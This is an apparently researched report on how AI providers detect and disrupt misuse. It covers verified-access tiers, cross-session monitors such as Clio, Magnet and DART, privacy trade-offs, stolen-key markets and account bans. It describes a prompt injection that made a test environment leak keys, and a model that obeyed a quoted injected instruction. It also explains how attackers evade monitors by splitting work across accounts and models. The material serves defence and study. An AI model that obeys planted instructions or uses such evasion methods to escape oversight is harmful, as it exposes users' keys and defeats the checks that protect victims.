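Users sometimes request a harmless task on harmful material. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks, including translating, summarising and polishing, on 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, such as violence and hate.

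Translation produced a harmful response for about 51% of the texts, averaged across the models. For a typical text, Qwen3 gave harmful responses on about four of the nine tasks, while Llama 3, an older model, averaged 0.18 tasks per text. Explicitly telling the models to check for safety substantially reduced harmful responses, so they could evidently recognise much of the harmful material when prompted to look for it.

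The exact percentages should be read with some caution because another model wrote the harmful texts and an automated moderation tool judged the responses. In the researchers' comparison, tools of this quality agreed with human judgments only about 80% of the time.

How often a model should refuse to summarise or translate harmful text is also debatable, and training it to recognise forbidden tasks does not settle the question. The user already has the text, so a summary may add little, and a moderator or journalist may need an accurate translation of a threat. But a translation can bring propaganda or a scam to people who could not have read the original.

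### Verified access

If the wording of a request doesn't reveal whether it is legitimate, a provider can instead find out who is asking. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited cyber activity outright and sends higher-risk dual-use work through a programme for verified defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

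| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers simulate attacks | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | The same kind of work on those systems, and research into the most severe techniques | None |

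Some activity remains forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything the user openly says is malicious. By default, members may use the access only for their own organisation's security and need separate approval to work for clients.

Individuals must show government identification, and organisations must supply their registration details. Testing firms that want Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, such as a recognised accreditation. A small firm without accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can provide a recent report, contract or client reference.

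Defense Access also requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. This matters because anyone who stole a verified member's key would face looser safeguards.

Biology has similar programmes. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives vetted institutions a less restricted version of its services. The institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program loosens safeguards for biology-related work.

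### Exclusion and gatekeeping

Verification inevitably leaves out some people who would use the access well. Anthropic reserves Red Team Access for organisations, so an independent penetration tester, however skilled, cannot get it. OpenAI's programme for selected institutions seems to leave out independent biologists. A new security firm may be unable to provide a client reference, and potential clients may prefer a competitor with better tools.

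In October 2026, Anthropic explained that it also considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that the organisation could be forced to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police. These are sensible ways to keep access from being diverted, but they count against honest defenders in countries with intrusive governments, who may need the help most.

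The provider also has much power over who can use its best models to defend themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants may try again after seven days, but the programme's description mentions no independent appeal. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government, which gives that government some influence over who may use these models to test another country's power grid.

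Supporters of gatekeeping think open access would be worse, particularly in biology. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks told The New York Times that only trusted researchers should have access to tools capable of the biological research in Anthropic's report. Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about its most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier cannot block the harmful uses of dual-use research while allowing the beneficial ones.

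The argument for restricting a capability is stronger when no other model offers it. If an open-weight model can do the same work, attackers can use that instead, and the restrictions mainly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Anthropic partly accepts this reasoning in cybersecurity, where it aims to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.

Checking credentials cannot establish what someone intends to do. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases might have passed a check of their qualifications, though not one that also considered their location and institution. Anthropic therefore requires most members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, so that it can look for misuse after approving them.

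## Detecting an operation across sessions and accounts

Once a provider has kept records of its customers' sessions, it can compare activity that looked harmless one exchange at a time. Suppose the man who sells fake hygiene certificates spreads his work over three accounts. He uses one to collect restaurant owners' names, another to write payment reminders, and a third to answer owners who ask which office issued the demand. Any of these accounts could belong to an honest business. A provider could connect them in roughly five steps:

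1. A model summarises each session, then summarises everything each account has done.
2. Software groups similar behaviour, which brings together accounts that keep mentioning the same certificate.
3. Investigators look for signs that the same people run the accounts, such as a shared payment card or identical instructions.
4. They compare what they have found with outside information, such as a complaint from a restaurant association.
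5. Someone reads the relevant conversations, checks whether the certificate exists, and decides whether the accounts broke the rules.

The order can vary. A complaint may come first, in which case investigators work back from it to the accounts.

### Summarising one user's sessions

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and its safety team needed a way to monitor how people used it. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a classifier that scores one click at a time cannot distinguish between the two.

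The method has two stages. First, a model condenses each request and reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens covering what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit in a model's context window, so in the second stage a model reads them together, usually for a single user, and reports on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating, which helps staff decide what to review, and cites specific exchanges. Reviewers read the cited exchanges and a random sample, which gives them a chance to notice if the report has misrepresented the user.

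Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found reports on whole users harder to evaluate, and describe those reports as highly reliable but give no error rate. An occasional omission does little damage when an operation leaves traces in dozens of summaries, but it could cause reviewers to miss an operation that was evident in only one interaction.

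The monitor can also catch harms that its instructions do not specifically mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst misuse it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### Grouping behaviour across users

Summarising one account at a time will not reveal a scheme that uses fifty accounts for one task each. Anthropic's Clio, introduced by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), looks for patterns across many users.

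A model writes a short description of each conversation's topic. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the conversations into groups. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

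Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Using Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts all requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. It also found accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it detected several schemes that a search for repeated wording would have missed.

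Analysts can also use Clio to find a classifier's mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers had been flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit material.

Clustering depends on repetition, so Clio is of little use for finding a single extreme case. Its clusters can also include innocent people who happen to do similar things, so Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

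Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and, in an August 2026 pilot, opened it to outside researchers. It has also been combining more kinds of evidence to investigate misuse. The risk score Guru and colleagues devised draws on an account's activity in Claude's chat service, Claude Code and the API, as well as classifier results and intelligence from outside the company. In June 2026 they wrote that Anthropic was developing signals for agentic misuse, such as a model carrying out many steps by itself or deciding where to go next in an intrusion.

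### Linking accounts

Two accounts can behave alike without belonging to the same people, so investigators need other evidence. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) suggest using payment methods, device characteristics, login tokens and internet addresses. All of these can mislead. Students in a dormitory may share an internet address, and a stolen API key connects the thief's activity to the victim's account.

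Repeated instructions are good evidence that sessions belong to the same operation when the instructions are long and unusual, as in the propaganda campaigns that reused standing instructions across hundreds of sessions. A short prompt that thousands of people have copied from a popular website would be weak evidence.

In the ShinyHunters cases, the suspected affiliates seemed to have separate tools and working methods, but Anthropic concluded from their similar approaches and objectives that they belonged to one overall operation. Such similarities are less direct and weaker evidence than a shared server, since rival gangs can also pursue the same goals in the same way.

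OpenAI was more cautious about a link between two Chinese influence operations. An account that posted a cartoon from one operation had also posted images of the Philippine president that the other operation's fake accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI considered this overlap insufficient to establish a connection, though it added to the impression of one.

Operators sometimes provide much better evidence themselves. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement did so by having ChatGPT edit status reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports about their social media activity. These work reports set out the operators' objectives, including building credible, long-lasting accounts, and revealed what they understood about the platforms' detection systems.

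Reports from other companies can confirm that activity in a provider's records is part of a real attack. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used this access to direct guests to malicious software. Anthropic could see the group's use of Claude. In July 2026, Microsoft published an account of the same method of theft and delivery, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

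### The base-rate problem

In the earlier example of false alarms from self-assessment, one conversation in 1,000 was harmful, but serious operations may be much rarer. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million sessions are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, the provider spends about 2,500 hours to find 95 malicious sessions. Catching every malicious session would add only five true alarms and would not reduce the workload.

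Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.001% helps far more. The provider then gets about 100 false alarms along with the 95 true ones, and people can check them all in about 49 hours. But a detector that good is hard to build, especially when the malicious sessions look ordinary.

### When several sessions help

Combining sessions can achieve a similar improvement without a better detector. Suppose the 10 million sessions come from a million accounts with ten sessions each, and ten of those accounts produced all 100 malicious sessions. The detector still wrongly flags 0.1% of honest sessions, but the provider now investigates an account only when the detector has flagged several of its sessions.

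How well this works depends on whether the false alarms are scattered at random or all come from the same people. For example, the detector might flag all 10,000 sessions from 1,000 honest security testers, whose work resembles an attack, and no sessions from anyone else. The overall rate would still be 0.1%.

| Flagged sessions needed to investigate an account | Honest accounts investigated, random errors | Honest accounts investigated, errors all from testers |
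|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,955 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 45 | 1,000 |
| 3 | probably none | 1,000 |

With random errors, a three-session rule almost eliminates false alarms and still catches all ten malicious accounts. Even if the detector were much worse and flagged only 30% of malicious sessions, the rule would still catch about six of the ten. The drawback is that the operation continues until the detector has flagged a third session.

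The rule doesn't help with the security testers. The same harmless job causes every flag on a tester's account, so the tenth flag adds no information to the first. Missed attacks can also be correlated. If an attacker begins every session with the same convincing cover story, a detector that misses the attack once will probably miss it every time.

A different kind of evidence is more useful here than another session. Suppose only one in 500 of the testers shares a payment card with an account that the provider has already banned, but half of the malicious accounts do. If the provider investigates only the flagged accounts that share such a card, it will investigate about two innocent testers instead of a thousand, but it will miss five of the ten malicious accounts.

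### Research on monitors with a memory

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a user's history helps detect misuse. Their monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400, and a model judged them together. They scored performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

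With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. It rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, so the judge has to be capable enough to use the history. More of the monitor's alarms were false when harmful prompts made up less of the attackers' traffic.

Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, works like a checklist. Experts first list the components needed for a particular kind of attack. After each session, a model reviews what the assistant produced and ticks any component that appeared. The ticks are permanent, and the system flags a user who has collected enough components of one attack. It ignores the user's explanation for wanting them, since anyone can falsely claim to be a student.

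Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the user's 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from looking across sessions. The percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios, which would mean Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that kept 20 messages. But Magnet held up better when the researchers filled a user's history with copies of the same messages, which pushed other evidence out of the 20-message list.

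The same split implies that Magnet wrongly flagged six harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, it would flag 36,000 of a million honest users. The real rate could be lower, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks, or higher, because Magnet keeps a record of past activity indefinitely. Over several years, an honest web developer may well produce login pages, email templates and hosting instructions, which are also the components of a phishing site. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and both Magnet and Brown and colleagues' monitor rely on the provider being able to link all the sessions to one user.

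### Watching the model's internal state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, published in October, monitor the agent's internal activations instead of its words. Each new message or tool result changes these activations. By comparing the changes during harmful and harmless tasks, the researchers found a direction in which harmful tasks tend to move them. Their system, DART, adds up the movement in that direction:

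risk score = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ = (current state − starting state) · *u*

Here *u* is the harmful direction and each *r* is the movement along it at one step. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so DART can calculate the score from the starting and current states alone. Several small movements can trigger an alarm just as one large movement can.

Ordinary work also shifts the state, for instance when a conversation gets longer or a tool returns a result. Over many steps, these harmless shifts can hide an attack. The researchers therefore adjusted *u* to remove the main patterns of change in harmless tasks, a step they call denoising.

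The researchers tested DART on six open-weight models, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless tasks from each of two benchmarks. They set the alarm threshold so that 10% of a separate group of harmless tasks triggered it.

| Benchmark | How the harm arises | Attacks caught | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk | A user divides a harmful task into acceptable-looking turns | 100% on every model | 12% on average, from 0% to 28% |
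| ASEval | Harmful instructions appear partway through an otherwise ordinary task | 60% to 85% | None |

Most of the improvement on ASEval came from denoising. Without it, the system caught only 7% to 40% of attacks. The system raised no false alarms in 40 tasks, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 7%. MT-AgentRisk is closer than ASEval to deliberate misuse, because in ASEval the person using the agent may be the victim.

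The researchers compared DART with two existing defences. AgentSpec checks each action against written rules, and it never triggered on the divided tasks because each action was allowed. ToolShield gives the agent safety advice about its tools before it starts. DART reminds the agent to stop when the score gets too high. Without any defence, 84% of the MT-AgentRisk attacks succeeded, compared with 55% with ToolShield and 25% with DART.

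DART detected the remaining attacks, but they succeeded because some models didn't follow the reminder. In a separate test of instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, the reminder raised the success rate of one type of attack on a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 33% to 87%. The reminder quotes the harmful instruction, and the researchers think the model treated the quotation as a new order.

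Wang and colleagues have shown that danger can build up detectably across steps that look acceptable individually. But a 12% false alarm rate would produce 1.2 million false alarms in 10 million sessions, so DART is better suited to triggering an automatic check that takes little computation than to sending cases to investigators. It adds only about 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. It works within a single session and needs access to the model's internal state, which a provider has but an outside investigator usually does not.

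### What a provider cannot see

Methods that compare sessions depend on stored data, and some customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep it. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want such an agreement. When Tamkin and colleagues described Clio in 2024, Anthropic's safety analyses excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with these agreements. A provider can still check an exchange as it happens, but without a history it cannot notice when a series of individually harmless requests adds up to something harmful.

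Another gap appears when operators use several companies' models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a probable Russian influence operation was using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models. In a May report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) discuss detecting offensive cyber agents. They write that the attackers who breached Mexican government systems combined Claude Code with GPT-4.1. They also cite an experiment in which two models produced malicious code 43% of the time when used together, compared with 3% when used separately.

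GTG-1002 was easier to map because Anthropic could see much of the campaign in its own records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as attackers spread their work across models and cloud services. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider is monitoring their use of it.

Providers also cannot see what happens to content once someone copies it elsewhere. Clio can show that fifty accounts are writing similar articles, but not whether anyone published or read them.

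### The privacy objection

People tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and employers' secrets, and the vast majority are doing nothing wrong. Monitoring across sessions intrudes on them more than checking each exchange separately, because it requires a stored history and can reveal things that no single conversation would. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that summaries could expose a small community even if they name nobody, that someone could use such a system to violate civil liberties, and that users might lose trust in the assistant.

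They reply that Clio lets a company understand how people use its model without having staff read raw conversations. For general research, models leave private details out of the summaries, software discards groups with too few accounts, and another model checks the results. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

Those protections do not fully apply to safety investigations. Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid because a rule that hid small groups would also hide a network of five malicious accounts. The main safeguards are therefore limits on which staff can see the results and a requirement that people investigate before banning anyone, though users largely have to trust that Anthropic follows both.

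The protections for general research can also fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. They assumed an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom and could add conversations designed to manipulate the system. The summaries then revealed the person's illness in up to 65% of cases.

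Anthropic acknowledged that such attacks pose a risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. As part of the August pilot, it also commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that an outside researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, might plant conversations in the data. Their experiment shows that several layers of filtering can fail together, but not that anyone has extracted private information from the live system. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

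*Urania* (2025) protects similar summaries more strongly, using differential privacy. This mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the published result, so the protection holds even if an attacker already knows a lot about the person. But it also makes the summaries of little use for enforcement, because a result that would be almost the same without a person's data cannot identify that person as a fraudster.

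Better accuracy partly answers the privacy objection, because each false alarm may lead a stranger to read an honest person's conversations. In the example with 10 million sessions, reducing false flags from 0.1% to 0.001% would spare about 9,900 sessions from review. The objection seems strongest against keeping everyone's full history indefinitely in case it becomes useful. It is weaker against a system that keeps records for a limited time and has people read them only when several kinds of evidence point to the same account.

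### What others can see

Some of the missing evidence is available to other organisations:

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, replies and tool results on its own service | Other companies' models and what happens to the output |
| Targeted organisation | Logins, commands and data leaving its network | The attacker's instructions and attacks on other victims |
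| Social media company | Account histories, and how posts spread | Drafts and planning |
| Outside investigator | Public posts, exposed servers and whatever victims share | Private account records |

A targeted organisation can detect an agent without knowing which model it uses. One sign is a sequence of commands too fast for a person to type. But many companies now run legitimate agents to manage their own computers, and these issue commands just as fast. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect malicious agents to hide among the legitimate ones and to vary their methods, which would make them harder to recognise from earlier attacks.

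One proposal is to give legitimate agents a lasting digital identity that others can verify, starting with the agents that deal with hospitals, banks and other critical services. Attackers who run their own models would mostly ignore the scheme, but if enough companies took part, defenders could set aside known agents and concentrate on unidentified ones.

They also recommend decoy systems that attract attacking agents. A decoy avoids much of the base-rate problem, because honest users have little reason to visit it. Decoys reveal only the attackers who find them, though, so organisations still need to monitor their real systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using AI to sort the growing number of alerts.

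Each step in an intrusion can give defenders another chance to detect it. If an attacker has to pass through five stages and the organisation has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the chance of noticing each stage rises to 30%, this falls to about 17%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues similarly point to research in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances. The five-stage calculation assumes that each stage offers a separate chance of detection, so it would not apply if the attacker had switched off the organisation's monitoring software at the start.

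Social media companies can use account histories to detect bots and rely less on the wording of posts, which AI can easily change. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) examined 2,432 Twitter accounts already labelled as human or automated. A detector that used only the accounts' histories did about as well as one that also used the text, even after the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human writing. Operators can partly get round this by buying old accounts, which come with a history.

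Outside investigators can connect evidence from several platforms, often because operators make mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed a server's address and the access codes for several messaging bots. Clues like these can be especially useful when attackers run their own models.

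## Cutting off access and disrupting operations

Once investigators have linked a set of accounts to an operation, the AI provider can close them, but the operation usually depends on other companies too. A man who sells fake hygiene certificates, for example, needs an AI assistant to write to restaurant owners, an email service to deliver the letters, a website to make his certificate office look real, and a payment company to collect the fees. Losing any of these would interrupt the fraud, though he could replace some of them in an afternoon.

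### What others can remove

| What an operation uses | Who can remove it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI accounts | The model provider | The Bangladeshi fake-news operator's 29 Claude accounts |
| API keys | The provider or the key's owner | The victim's key that a ShinyHunters affiliate used for three weeks |
| Payment services | Banks and payment companies | The outside companies that took payments for the dating apps |
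| Hosting and web addresses | Hosting companies and domain registrars, sometimes under a court order | The French agency's roughly 70 news sites |
| Social media profiles | The social media company | The agency's 250 or more commenting accounts on X |
| App-store listings | Apple and Google | The studio's more than 20 dating apps |

Removing something that many parts of an operation share is often the most useful step. The French agency ran all its news sites from a single deployment on a hosting service, so the host could in principle take them all down at once, whereas X would have to find more than 300 accounts. Anthropic published the identifier that links the sites so that other companies could use it.

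Removing accounts and apps that take a long time to replace also helps. Anyone can open a new ChatGPT account in minutes, but an X account with 600,000 followers may have taken years to build, and a banned dating app has to pass the app store's review again.

Some suppliers serve many criminals at once. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against cybercrime, includes its action against RedVDS, a service that rented out cheap, disposable virtual computers. Customers used them for fraud, with help from AI tools in picking targets and impersonating people. Microsoft attributes about $70 million in reported American losses since March 2025 to RedVDS. In January 2026, Microsoft and police in several countries seized the service's infrastructure and took its customer portals offline, which would have interrupted many otherwise unrelated frauds.

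### The market in stolen keys

Companies sometimes leave API keys exposed in public code, mobile apps and websites, which criminals constantly search. They also steal keys and login tokens with malware. Brokers then sell the stolen access to resellers, who advertise discounted use of AI models. A reseller sends its customers' requests through a pool of stolen keys and tokens, replacing each one when it stops working.

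Some customers want to disguise an attack. Others live in countries where the provider does not offer its service, or buy because of the price. The dating studio got access to Claude through such resellers in China.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which cancelling a stolen key did not solve the problem, because malware on the victim's computer collected the new one too.

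Resellers can also make money from users' conversations. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained models on transcripts of people's exchanges with Claude. It says SenseTime bought the transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that kept logs. Anyone who pastes a contract or a medical record into a discounted service may be giving it to strangers.

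A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power, as well as a disguise and something to sell. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that a business can run up a bill of $100,000 in minutes. By contrast, a long run on a British test network cost about $168 in model use, presumably because one attacker uses much less computing power than a reseller with thousands of customers.

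An attacker with only a few targets may value the disguise more, as the ShinyHunters affiliates perhaps did. A spending limit would reduce the key owner's losses but would not remove the disguise.

### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020, a group of Russian-speaking criminals, broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or from buyers on criminal forums.

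The group then turned to the AI industry. One target was a company that used an automated test environment to evaluate AI models. The attackers planted malicious instructions in material that the environment processed, which caused it to reveal the keys it held, including working keys for several model providers. The group's software automatically switched to these keys, so the company was paying for attacks on itself and others.

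Next, the group tried similar methods on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic says the criminals took the keys from its customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic can watch for unusual use of a key, but it cannot prevent thefts that happen because a customer stored the key carelessly. It advises companies to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems, and to buy access only through authorised channels.

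### Banning accounts and revoking keys

A ban is the quickest response because the provider can impose it without anyone's permission. It works best when the provider closes all the accounts behind the operation at once. If it closed only one of the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts, he could keep using the other 28.

For large networks of fake accounts, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation using them instead of banning the accounts one by one. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. But criminals can get around identity checks. GTG-50020 used bots to open verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces, and it tricked people into completing identity checks that the criminals then used.

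A provider that bans an account immediately may alert the operator before finding the operator's other accounts. If it waits, it may learn about the whole network, but more victims could lose money in the meantime. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic banned accounts while it was still mapping the operation.

Stolen keys need different treatment because the account belongs to the victim. The provider or the owner can revoke the key, but any legitimate software that uses it then stops working until someone installs a new one. Attackers who are still inside the victim's network may steal the replacement. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also created new keys and logins in their victims' accounts to keep access after the victims changed the ones they knew about. Revoking a key therefore ends the misuse only if the victim also finds out how the attackers got it and removes anything they left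 behind.

### Warning victims and other companies

A model provider may know about an intrusion before the victim does, because the attacker has been describing the victim's network to the model. Anthropic notified organisations attacked by GTG-1002 and contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases.

Warning the victims of a fraud can be harder. The dating studio's customers talked to Claude through the studio's apps, so Anthropic may not have had their names or addresses. Apple and Google were probably better able to reach people who had installed the apps. Anthropic gave both companies details about the publishers' identities and how the apps had evaded review, but it does not report what they did with the information.

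Sharing information can also reveal operations that a company would have missed on its own. OpenAI noticed that someone it had previously caught was active on its platform again and sent Anthropic a tip. Anthropic investigated and found a Kenyan operator who was using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts. A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner also led Anthropic to the propaganda operation at the radio station in the Central African Republic.

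Public reports can have the same effect. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic published its findings about an operation using Claude, and OpenAI recognised the same actor behind it. Without that report, the companies might have thought they were dealing with separate groups. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-speaking users whose activity overlapped with phishing described in security companies' reports. In at least one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they used to open a ChatGPT account.

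Companies share precise indicators, such as internet addresses and account names, but an operator can easily change many of them. Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer, because reorganising an operation takes more effort than renting a new server, but they are also more likely to match innocent people.

Publishing too much can help the operators. After people began discussing long dashes as a sign of AI writing, one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave them out, or perhaps removed them by hand. OpenAI thinks the scammers had been following the discussion. Private sharing reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's account, as critics of the GTG-1002 report complained.

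### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A company can ask a court for powers it does not have itself. The best-known example involving AI is Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139, a network that sold illicit access to image generators and other AI services.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network that got into AI services using customers' keys and passwords it found exposed in public sources. Its members then altered the services' capabilities and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

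Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. Each image was a single harmful output, but the user who made it got access through an organised business with suppliers, software and customers in several countries.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The judge authorised the company to seize a website central to the scheme (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

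The website's seizure and the publication of the court papers alarmed members, who speculated about who the defendants were and blamed each other. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse someone else, and others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online. Microsoft considers this reaction proof of a powerful deterrent effect. It is evidence that the lawsuit frightened people and damaged their trust in one another, but it doesn't show how many gave up the trade.

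In its later summary, Microsoft says that a court order let it seize the domains used to sell the access, which cut off the group's revenue. It mentions no damages, arrests or final judgment. By contrast, Microsoft reports that arrests in Nigeria followed a 2025 action against a phishing service, and that an Egyptian court imprisoned members of another phishing group in February 2026, about 15 months after Microsoft had seized their websites. The Storm-2139 network is known only to have lost its websites and some of its anonymity.

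The network may not have depended on Microsoft alone. Microsoft's proposed amended complaint alleges that one defendant's software used what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Revoking every stolen Microsoft key would not have affected the Google keys.

Civil cases have some advantages over criminal ones. A company can bring one itself, and a court can order the seizure of a website even if the defendants are unknown or live abroad. But a civil court cannot imprison anyone, and a seizure does little to an operation that can quickly move to a country where the order has no force. Police can make arrests if the suspects' government cooperates, which is unlikely when the suspects work for that government.

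### Do operators come back?

Some operators clearly do return after a ban. In October 2025, OpenAI listed "Stop News", an influence operation of likely Russian origin, under "recidivist" activity. Its video prompts seemed to be meant for other companies' models, so a second ban could stop only part of its work.

The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured shows how an operator can prepare for a ban. Anthropic attributes the campaign, which collected Claude's reasoning to train other models, to the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic does not report how much traffic the first ban eliminated, or for how long.

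A platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude recovered almost as quickly. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and helped take down the networks that disguised its location, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, he was developing the platform through ordinary Claude subscriptions under new identities. The researchers who used the platform kept reaching Claude through other companies whose data Anthropic did not retain under its agreements with them.

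Not every new campaign is the return of an earlier one. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the Russian network behind the fake expert institute, which OpenAI banned in August 2026, was distinct from previously documented Russian operations. The case still shows that a ban may remove little of an operation. OpenAI considered the network's infrastructure more significant than its audience, and closing the ChatGPT accounts did not remove the institute's website or Telegram channels.

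Even when an operator always returns, bans can reduce what he achieves. The effect depends on how quickly the provider finds him and how long he needs to recover:

share of time operating = days until the ban ÷ (days until the ban + days until the return)

Suppose the hygiene-certificate fraudster comes back after every ban and works at the same rate each time.

| Provider bans him after | He returns after | Share of time operating |
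|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 days | 91% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 30 days | 9% |

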